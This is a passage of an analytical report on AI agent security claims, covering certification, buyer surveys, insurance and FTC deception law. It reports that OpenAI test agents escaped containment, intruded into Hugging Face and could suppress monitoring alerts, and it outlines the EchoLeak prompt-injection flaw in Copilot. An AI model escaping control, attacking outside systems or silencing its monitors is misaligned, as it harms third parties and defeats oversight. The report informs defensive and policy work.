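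Some governments require certified products, and one equipment maker said it used Common Criteria certification to get access to government markets around the world. A startup whose customers were "not that security-focused" preferred to spend its money on new features.

Sun and colleagues found many of their respondents through a Common Criteria conference, a users' forum and the scheme's website, so the sample probably overrepresented people with an interest in certification. That makes the sellers' doubts more striking, but sellers can be wrong about what customers want. The few buyers they quote disagreed with each other. One needed to see a vendor's certificate, while another said the decision was influenced by how well a product worked in practice and how easy it was to run, "not a certification".

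The cost and delay of certification also discourage vendors. Sun and colleagues cite an average cost of about $250,000 and a wait of six months to a year. One vendor complained that the certificate covered a specific release, which was "years old by the time certification is obtained". This would be a bigger problem for an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

### What buyers of agents say and what they do

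Buyers can judge a product again when its contract comes up for renewal. Okta's *Survey* (2026) reports that 98% of decision-makers will take controls for AI agents into account in their renewals "to some degree". Okta, which sells identity products, commissioned the research firm AlphaSights to survey 150 IT and security decision-makers. Only 17% called these controls a significant requirement, while 59% said they would have a strong positive influence and 22% expected a moderate one.

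Okta also promotes Cross App Access, a protocol that lets a company approve and revoke agents' access to its applications. It says 95% of respondents thought a standard protocol like this would improve their confidence in deploying AI. Few security managers would say a security standard would reduce their confidence, so the question was almost certain to produce a high figure. Okta describes the 76% who expected at least a strong influence as people who care about agent controls in one sentence and about Cross App Access in another, but a buyer may want good controls without caring which protocol provides them.

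The renewal figures are also predictions. A software company could check them by comparing renewal rates between customers who use its agent controls and those who do not, though customers who care about security may differ in other ways.

Companies in VentureBeat's June 2026 survey rated their agent security tools 4.2 out of 5, and 59% planned to change their tools within a year, which could mean a "new, additional, or replacement" product. VentureBeat concluded that companies were satisfied with controls they were "simultaneously preparing to replace", but a company can be happy with its filter and still want to add a tool that isolates its riskiest agents. Only 82 of the 107 companies gave a rating, and the others may have been less satisfied or had no opinion.

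Of the companies, 82% named a control from an AI developer or cloud company as their main protection, and many planned to consider the same kind of supplier again. They were most often considering products from OpenAI (34%), Google (30%) and Anthropic (29%), and much less often products from specialist vendors. A company that gets both its agent and its protection from one developer relies on that developer for the safety claim and for protection if the claim is wrong.

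VentureBeat suspected that the high ratings reflected convenience more than proven protection. Consistent with this, companies with more than 1,000 employees had more incidents and near-misses and rated their tools lower, at 3.97 on average compared with 4.36 at smaller companies. But large companies may have higher standards, or may have more incidents simply because they run more agents. thenote.app's *Agentic security*, which summarises a later VentureBeat report, says confidence in these borrowed defences has since fallen.

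Buyers' concerns are a poor predictor of what they plan to buy. In Okta's survey, 80% were concerned about agents having too much access. In VentureBeat's, only 12% were considering a product that manages agents' identities, and the share was about the same among companies that shared credentials and had already had an incident. The two surveys asked different people, and a company can often remove permissions or issue separate credentials without buying anything. But a rule that each agent must have its own identity works only if it is enforced. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of organisations had such a rule and enforced it, while another 32.2% had one but did not enforce it consistently.

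Even these figures are self-reported by companies. Purchase records and customers' actual agent settings would be better evidence of what buyers do, and sellers hold much of that data.

### Who would pay for better tests

About two-thirds of Hubback's interviewees favoured independent assessments with published methods. To show why customers might share the cost, Debate Security gave the example of an attacker who spends $500,000 looking for a flaw in a product while each customer spends $10,000 testing it. Fifty such customers could match the attacker's spending by pooling their budgets, but if they tested separately, they would probably repeat many of the same basic checks.

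Interviewees discussed four ways to pay for assessments: the vendor pays, each buyer pays, an industry association pays, or the vendor and buyer split the cost. Most preferred to have the vendor pay once and include the cost in the product's price. That avoids paying for the same work many times, but it gives assessors an incentive to attract vendors by being lenient. Debate Security therefore wanted regulators to set standards for the assessors and audit their work. An association funded by buyers would avoid that conflict of interest, but its members would have to agree on how to divide the cost.

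A tester's source of funding can also change. In 2020, Debate Security listed NSS Labs as a company whose reports buyers paid for. By 2026, NSS Labs was publishing papers with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft.

Debate Security cites a MITRE test as a promising example of shared testing. In late 2019, MITRE tried the methods of the hacking group APT29 on products from 21 vendors. It published what each product detected but did not score or rank the products. Buyers could use the results to look for the kinds of detection they needed. However, the attack was already public and vendors could prepare for it, so the test showed little about how the products would handle a new one. MITRE also did not look for flaws in the products themselves.

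Garrison could gain commercially from deeper testing. Debate Security named it among the vendors that already supply the most secure government environments, and recommended that private companies move toward the standards of those environments. The recommendation may still be right, but some of the assessments Debate Security had in mind could take more than a year's work. An agent can change several times in that period, so a shared test of agents would need parts that assessors can rerun with little effort after each update.

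### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An auditor collects evidence every year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, and that testing must include thousands of hostile prompts. These checks assess an agent's behaviour much more directly than a SOC 2 audit, which covers data security.

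An AIUC-1 certificate applies to what the developer submits. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* says AIUC-1 verifies "a specific AI system or product". Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one and which to certify. A company could get a certificate for an agent that answers delivery questions and truthfully call itself certified while selling an uncertified agent that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. If the developer replaces the model the day after a test, customers could use the new model for almost three months before the next test.

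The developer also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps applicants find and fix gaps during a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. This should make some agents safer, but it means AIUC helps applicants prepare for its own tests.

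Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that insurance losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC, which gives them a reason to be strict. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. AIUC's investors are another possible source of conflict. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, they include one of Anthropic's founders, who therefore has a stake in both an agent developer and a company that certifies agents.

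In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assessment that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing, but it does not remove the conflict between testing agents and earning money from insuring them.

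### Insurance and contract warranties

An insurer can assess a company's agents before offering a policy, and the customer pays for that assessment through the premium. The insurer is deciding whether it can cover the company at a profit, not whether the agents are safe. Some of Hubback's interviewees thought that insurers wrote many cyber policies without a detailed assessment, and could do so because the cover was weak and they capped claims heavily. A company with insurance for its agents may therefore have faced very little scrutiny.

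Buyers also need to check which losses a policy covers. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property insurance. Explicit wording reduces arguments over whether a policy applies to AI. But intellectual property insurance covers disputes over things like patents and copyright, so a company worried that an agent will delete its database needs a different policy.

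An ordinary contract warranty may involve no assessor. The seller makes a promise, and the buyer has to show that the seller broke it. Stojan cites an Arkose Labs survey in which only 26% of business leaders were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. An insurer can back a warranty, which should give it a reason to check the product, but Hubback found that insurers had been accepting vendors' marketing material as evidence.

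A warranty is easier to enforce if it promises a test result. A contract could require a filter to catch 95% of an agreed set of attacks and wrongly flag no more than one harmless message in 1,000. The buyer could then prove a breach by running the test, without waiting for an attack or tracing its cause. The promise would cover only the attacks and messages in the test set, so the buyer would need to keep part of the set secret from the vendor and update it regularly.

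Small customers may not be able to get such terms. One CISO told Hubback, "I don't have the same buying power to demand quality as the government does". But if a government or a large bank made its purchase conditional on getting test results and the right to publish them, smaller customers could use the results too.

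## What the law requires of a safety claim

Advertising law still gives some protection to customers too small to negotiate a warranty. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC enforces the ban against developers and security vendors as it does against other sellers. Most cases about AI products concern deception, because proving unfairness requires evidence of substantial injury that customers could not avoid.

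### How the FTC judges a claim

The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983. What a seller says, leaves out or does is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone.

When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A bank's head of security knows that "protects against prompt injection" can't mean protection against every attack, but the owner of a car rental business may not. The same claim could therefore be acceptable in a technical paper but deceptive on a sales page for small companies. An interpretation can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of buyers read the claim that way.

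The FTC looks at the "net impression" of an advertisement, and sellers must disclose any necessary qualification prominently and unambiguously (Federal Register, 2016). Suppose a developer advertises "zero successful attacks" in large type and adds "in 129 browser scenarios" in a footnote. The footnote is accurate, but it may not be enough if buyers take the headline to cover everything the agent does. An older FTC guide for supplement makers, *Dietary Supplements*, says advertisers need evidence for each reasonable interpretation of an advertisement.

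### Evidence before the claim

Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, which the FTC calls substantiation. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. A vendor that advertises a 95% detection rate without testing its filter is therefore breaking the law, even if a later test confirms the rate. The duty does not cover vague praise such as "the agent your team will love", which no test could support or refute.

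If an advertisement states a level of evidence, the seller must have at least that much. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever", which requires a reliable survey of doctors. If the advertisement states no level of evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. By these criteria, a safety claim about a filter presumably needs stronger evidence if the filter protects payments than if it protects a newsletter folder.

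In February 2023, FTC staff published a blog post on claims about AI products. According to the law firm Cooley, staff told sellers to ask themselves whether they were exaggerating what the product could do, whether they were promising that it worked better than a product without AI, whether they knew its risks, and whether it used AI at all. Staff warned that a performance claim would be deceptive if it held only for some users or under limited conditions and the seller did not say so clearly. They also said that companies selling technology developed by others could not escape responsibility by calling it a "black box". This warning is relevant to the many companies that build agents on someone else's model and point to the model developer's safety tests.

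The FTC's leadership and AI policy have changed since the 2023 post, so it is unclear whether the agency still endorses it. The post was staff advice without the force of law, but the rules it explained on exaggeration and evidence come from Section 5 and older FTC policies, which the agency still enforces. The post's advice to look for foreseeable risks and biased results before release is less likely to still apply, because the current leadership concentrates on false statements.

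### Claims and evidence in four cases

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 such FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that the FTC began more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two sources may define AI washing differently. Both come from law firms that advise companies worried about enforcement, so they too have a commercial reason to make enforcement look common.

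Four cases are especially relevant to agents and the products that protect them. The details of the Air AI case come from *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026).

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | What the order required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% | The scanners missed weapons, and a more sensitive setting led to 50% false alarms | Evidence for future claims, and a right for some schools to cancel |
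| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was about 53% | No false, misleading or unsupported claims |
| Air AI | Buyers of its conversational AI would probably earn substantial income and could get refunds | The earnings claims were unsupported and the refund promises false | A ban on selling business opportunities, and an $18 million judgment |
| Cox Media Group and two smaller firms | An AI tool targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices, with consent | No such tool existed, and the firms were reselling email lists | $930,000 in total, and no misrepresentations about their services, voice data or targeting |

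Evolv is the closest match to a vendor of AI agent security, because its scanners, like prompt injection filters, raise more false alarms when set to catch more threats. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. According to the FTC, school officials made the system more sensitive and got a 50% false alarm rate. If that means the scanner flagged half of the people carrying nothing dangerous, a school with 1,000 students would have had about 500 unnecessary searches every morning. In 2023, Evolv added another setting to catch more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

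The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have evidence for any claim that its scanners detect weapons, any claim that they ignore harmless items, and any claim that they do both together. A security vendor held to the same rule could not advertise the detection rate from a strict setting beside the false alarm rate from a lenient one. Evolv's evidence must come from qualified people who used methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

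The FTC also objected to how Evolv described an outside test. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that Evolv had promoted a report on its scanners as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the testers' conferences. A vendor may pay for a test of its agent security product and publish the result, but calling that test independent could be deceptive if the vendor helped decide what went into the report.

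Workado's AI detector was weak on the kind of text many customers wanted to check. DiResta reports that the company claimed to have developed it using material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC said it was trained mainly for academic writing. If half the texts in a test are AI-written, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so the detector's 53% accuracy is close to useless. A security vendor would run a similar risk if it tested its product on public lists of attacks and advertised the score to companies whose agents read invoices.

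The Air AI case is an early one about an agent-like product, but it does little to clarify what a developer may say about safety, because the FTC objected to promises about income, growth and refunds. DiResta does not mention any allegation that the AI took a harmful action.

Cox Media Group's customers were small businesses, so the FTC's case against it shows that Section 5 protects companies as well as individuals. DLA Piper found that seven of the FTC's last eight AI-washing cases involved claims made to businesses, which are also the main buyers of agents and agent security tools. The FTC (2026) made the Cox orders final on August 27, having also accused the two smaller firms of giving Cox misleading sales material to use on its customers. A security vendor that gives resellers an exaggerated brochure could face the same charge.

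### How much an exaggeration can cost

A seller that the FTC catches exaggerating may keep much of the money it made. The FTC had long used one part of the law to recover money for past deception, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this part allows only court orders about future conduct. Evolv's order therefore included no refunds. It let schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. One commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, objected even to that. Ferguson supported the cancellation right but thought it was barely within the FTC's authority.

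Schools lost this right to cancel if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had bought more after using the first ones for over 45 days. The order does not give the reason, but these customers had more chance to learn how well the scanners worked. A company that tries out an agent before buying it will usually make a better decision, but under an order like this one, it might not be able to cancel if the advertising turned out to be false.

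Cox and the two smaller firms agreed to pay. According to DLA Piper, if they had refused, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then bring a second case in federal court. The larger judgment against Air AI probably resulted from other rules, since that case also involved telemarketing and the sale of business opportunities.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, and to review past orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service for generating customer reviews, because people could use one to write fake ones. DiResta reports that the FTC now thought the original complaint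 had not described a violation, because it had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would.

Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, had opposed the Rytr order but supported the complaint against Evolv in full. The difference is that the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about its own product. By the same reasoning, a developer does not break the law merely by selling an agent that criminals could misuse, but it may break the law by claiming without evidence that they cannot.

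In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems away from accurate answers. The FTC said companies might be deceiving consumers if they distorted outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims, and that state laws requiring such distortion could conflict with federal law. Its main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

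DiResta writes that, under the proposal, a company can violate Section 5 by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are, though the outputs themselves are not necessarily violations. A developer that called its agent's mistakes "extremely rare" would then need to know how often they happen. Companies could correct buyers' expectations with a clear disclosure, but not with one hidden in the terms of service.

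Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complained that the proposal did not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that it violated the First Amendment, exceeded the FTC's powers and was vague enough for officials to use it to pressure companies informally. They compared it to a rule requiring newspapers with an undisclosed ideology to change their editing or carry a government-approved disclaimer.

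The disagreement depends partly on whether a language model has a neutral state that a developer can distort. The FTC argues that companies market their systems as accurate, so buyers expect developers to aim for accuracy. The three groups reply that turning a model into a useful product always involves human judgements about which answers are better, so there is no unaltered version to return to. They seem right about how developers make these systems, but a company can still lie about the judgements it has made.

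The three groups accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing and "security representations". The duty to have evidence for a safety claim therefore doesn't depend on who wins this argument. The comment period ended on July 31, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

### Who answers for what an agent does

At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Ferguson said existing law makes companies answer for their AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts Ferguson's argument that people would not ask what to do about a tool that had done what someone told it to do. This is consistent with his view of Rytr, whose customers would have had to decide for themselves to post fake reviews.

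Calling the agent a tool rules out blaming the agent, but in a case like PocketOS it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the customer, the agent's developer and the hosting company.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need permanent records of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. A speech alone can't create a legal duty to keep such records, but a company without them would struggle to defend a claim about what its agents do.

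On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the investigation had begun in the summer.

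Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the agency wanted marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. The FTC could use these to compare what the companies promised with what they knew at the time. It had not accused either company of breaking the law.

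The FTC announced its investigation of AI labs a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments, since a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived people who relied on it. That makes voluntary commitments more meaningful but also gives companies a reason to word them loosely.

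### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face during a test. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

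The unfair-practices claim depends partly on what OpenAI told people. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is troubling, but we would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each event was to tell how often testing goes badly wrong.

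OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. It also said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps could help prevent another attack, but they do not show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate.

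A court may struggle to decide whether those assurances mattered to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and a company choosing an agent to handle its invoices may not care how the developer tests unreleased models. The company might care if it took the assurances as a sign of how the developer handles risk in general. The public nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because it concerns the danger to the public, regardless of what OpenAI said. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

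Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, citing its disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Developers' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer, but withholding information about incidents is also legally risky, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding the full extent of its own. A developer can reduce both risks by publishing its failures alongside its safety claims and keeping the claims consistent with those failures.

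### A danger claim, a safety claim and a protection claim

Suppose a security vendor writes, "AI agents can expose your company to data theft." This danger claim would almost certainly pass the FTC's test, because it is true and a reasonable buyer would not take "can" to mean that theft is common. But the claim "One in three companies lost data to an agent last year" gives a rate. If that figure comes from a survey that also counted suspected incidents, buyers will think the danger is greater than the evidence shows and may buy a product because of it.

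A developer might claim, "Our agent is secure against prompt injection." An office manager could reasonably take this to mean such attacks almost never work. If one attacker in ten succeeds after repeated attempts in the developer's own tests, the claim is misleading. It is also material, because the manager may give the agent access to the company's email because of it. The developer could safely publish the measured rate with the number of attempts and the type of task.

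A company could replace a specific safety claim with "built with security in mind", which would need little evidence beyond some work on security. The law punishes a false number more readily than an empty phrase, so cautious lawyers can make safety claims less informative as well as more truthful.

A vendor that claims its filter "blocks 99% of attacks on agents" would need a test with enough attacks like those its customers face, run at the setting its customers use. If the filter stopped 99 of 100 attacks, the true rate could be as low as about 94.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the 100 were a random sample. If it stopped 990 of 1,000, the lower limit would be about 98.2%. The FTC has no fixed minimum number of attacks, and would look at what testing experts consider reasonable.

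Leaving out the false alarm rate could also make the protection claim deceptive. If the filter reaches 99% only by blocking a tenth of harmless messages, many buyers would want to know that before paying.

### Why general danger claims are hard to reach

The FTC could act against Office Depot because the company told individual customers that their computers showed signs of malware. A general warning about agents doesn't describe anyone's computer, and it may not mention a product whose performance the FTC could test. Customers who buy too much protection because of such a warning may never find out, and therefore may not complain.

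Free speech law is another obstacle, because a threat report or an essay about an incident may count as research or commentary, which gets more protection than advertising. The FTC decides whether speech is commercial using factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, including whether the text refers to a product and whether its publisher has an economic motive. A security vendor always has an economic motive, but a report that never mentions the vendor's products is much harder to treat as an advertisement than one that ends by offering a demonstration.

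There is a good argument that the law reaches further than this. If a vendor puts an alarming statistic directly above a description of its product, the net impression may be that the danger is common and the product will reduce it. The vendor would then need evidence for both claims. A survey percentage is also an objective claim, like the one about two out of three doctors. The FTC has dealt with such claims for decades, and Preston's *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising* covers its orders about advertisements that cited tests or surveys.

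This argument seems right about specific figures. When Gravitee first announced its 88% figure, it made clear that the figure included suspected incidents. The company's later wording about data leaks would be harder to defend if the FTC treated it as advertising. A vendor that repeats another company's statistic on a sales page could also have to show a reasonable basis for it.

The argument is weaker when a vendor tells true stories but selects them. An article about PocketOS that doesn't mention the recovery of the data might contain a material omission, but the vendor could reply that it relied on the founder's own account. If a vendor reports only dramatic incidents but describes them all accurately, the FTC may have no false statement to challenge.

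The cases DiResta and DLA Piper describe all concern what a product does, how well it works, or what its buyers will earn. Until the FTC brings a case about a survey of agent incidents, vendors can only guess how strictly it would apply the rules to such surveys.

### European law and self-regulation

The European Union's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising also protects business customers. It requires member states to let their courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim, where appropriate, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. In the United States, a seller breaks the law simply by advertising a claim without evidence. The European definition of misleading advertising is broader in one respect, because it covers deception likely to injure a competitor even if it doesn't affect what buyers do. That could help a developer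 whose agent a vendor has falsely called dangerous, but general warnings about agents are hard to challenge in Europe too.

American companies also regulate their advertising voluntarily through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews national advertising for accuracy. Fleischaker reports that the NAD has objected to companies that advertised AI features before they were available, used demonstrations that the product could not consistently match, or based productivity claims on users' impressions rather than measurements. The last objection would also apply to a vendor that cited customer satisfaction as proof that its filter stops attacks.

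Decisions by the National Advertising Division (NAD) are not legally binding, but regulators and lawyers can use them. Competitors can also bring complaints, though vendors have little reason to challenge exaggerated claims of danger that help them all.

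## When vendor content improves practice and when it distorts risk

The law rarely applies to vendors that tell true but selective stories, so the effect of those stories depends largely on how readers respond. A warning about agents improves security only if a reader notices it, judges the likelihood of the danger reasonably well, chooses a measure that addresses it, and implements that measure. A company can estimate the danger correctly but buy the wrong product, or buy the right one and never finish installing it. An exaggerated warning can still do some good if it leads a reader to remove a permission that an agent never needed.

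### Why memorable incidents seem common

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This availability heuristic often works because common events are usually easier to recall, but it misleads people when something else makes an event memorable. An online essay on Read the Sequences, also titled *Availability*, describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. The essay suggests this may be because people talk more about murders than suicides.

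Suppose 80,000 companies use agents and one in 1,000 suffers a serious deletion each year. That makes 80 deletions, enough for a new story every four or five days. Nobody writes about the other 79,920 companies, so someone who reads every story could easily think a deletion is likely. The stories would all be true, but each company's chance of a deletion would still be only 0.1% a year.

The PocketOS deletion was memorable because it took nine seconds and was followed by a "confession", but neither detail is evidence of how often agents delete databases. Judging risk by the examples that come to mind can also make people underestimate a danger. A charity that relied on vendors' threat reports in the 2010s would have read little about attacks on groups like itself, and might have thought it was safer than it was.

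### How a belief spreads among buyers

In an availability cascade, people repeat a belief, which makes it easier to recall and therefore more plausible, so more people repeat it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes two motives for repeating the belief. People who know little about a risk rely on what others seem to believe, and people who have private doubts may go along with the common view to protect their reputations. A security chief could have both motives for buying an agent firewall that competitors already have.

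Relying on others is often reasonable, but it misleads people who mistake repetition for independent evidence. Suppose a manager thinks agents are equally likely to pose a serious or a minor risk to the company, and that a survey is three times as likely to be alarming if the risk is serious as if it is minor. After one alarming survey, the manager should be 75% confident that the risk is serious. Three independent surveys with alarming results would justify about 96% confidence. If three articles all repeat Gravitee's 88% figure under different companies' names, the manager should still be 75% confident.

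Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and they include businesses among them. They don't think all these efforts are harmful, since some draw attention to long-neglected problems. To limit the harm, they propose an accessible public database of scientific information about risks, among other reforms. They were writing about government regulation, so applying their theory to companies that buy security tools is an inference. But a similar database could help these buyers if it linked each statistic about agents to the original question and sample.

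### What fear appeals achieve

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they may suffer if they ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or no message.

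On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward the advice by 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw a fear appeal was closer to the advice than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest, and results varied widely. In some studies people moved away from the advice, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

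More frightening messages were not clearly more effective than moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed this comparison, the average difference was close to zero (−0.05), but the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest gain or loss is still possible.

Fear appeals had about twice the effect (an average of 0.43 rather than 0.21) when they assured people that they could take the recommended step or that it would work. These figures come from different sets of studies, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But the assurance plausibly matters, because frightened people who see no practical way to reduce the danger can still reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

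An office manager who is warned only that agents could leak the company's documents can do little except worry or ban agents. The warning is more useful if the manager also learns that removing the agent's access to the payroll folder takes five minutes.

This also helps explain why vendors put a product directly after an alarming story. A protection claim assures readers that a step will work, and such assurances seem to make fear more persuasive whether or not they are true. The studies measured whether people moved toward the advice but did not test whether the advice was good. That gap matters more when the person giving the advice earns money from one particular step.

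Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals had a larger effect on one-time actions (0.43) than on repeated ones (0.21). Buying a product is closer to a one-time action than reviewing agents' permissions every month is, so fear may be more effective at selling products than at maintaining good practice.

*Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023) pooled 383 studies from 341 articles and found a similar pattern in computer security. People's belief in a protective step was a better predictor of their motivation to protect themselves than the threat was. The rewards of carrying on as before strongly reduced that motivation. For a company that uses agents, those rewards could include the time saved by leaving approval steps switched off.

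A warning can also frighten people without clearly changing their estimate of the danger. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with about 1,500 participants in which prominent, threatening warnings produced more fear and stronger intentions to act than less prominent, milder ones. But which of the five groups participants were in explained less than 3% of the variation in fear or in intentions, and the groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerable participants felt.

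People don't always act on their intentions. Dupuis, Renaud and Jennings, in *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term*, found that fear strengthened people's intentions to use better passwords but also caused largely negative feelings. Renaud and Dupuis (2019), in *Cyber Security Fear Appeals*, found that studies varied so much in design and results that it was hard to derive advice from them. Few studies in this field followed up with participants to see whether the effect lasted. Of the 54 vaccination studies in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behaviour, and it found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

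Researchers still disagree about how much fear helps. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that it triggers defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. Most of the evidence concerns health or individual computer users, so it may not apply to companies buying protection for agents. Such a purchase can involve several people and take months, by which time the fear may have faded.

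### Repairs that followed vendors' research

There is more direct evidence that vendors' research can lead to repairs in agent products. In January 2025, Aim Security, a startup that sold protection for AI systems, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, could have exposed a company's private data without any mistake by the user. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers had spent about three months studying Copilot. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish the repairs before publishing its research in June.

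Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, so the fix protected every Copilot user without anyone installing anything. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said nobody had exploited it. The number of attacks the fix prevented is unknown, but closing a critical flaw before any known attack is a clear benefit.

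The fix took about five months, which Aim's technology chief, Adir Gruss, considered very slow. He said this was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of vulnerability.

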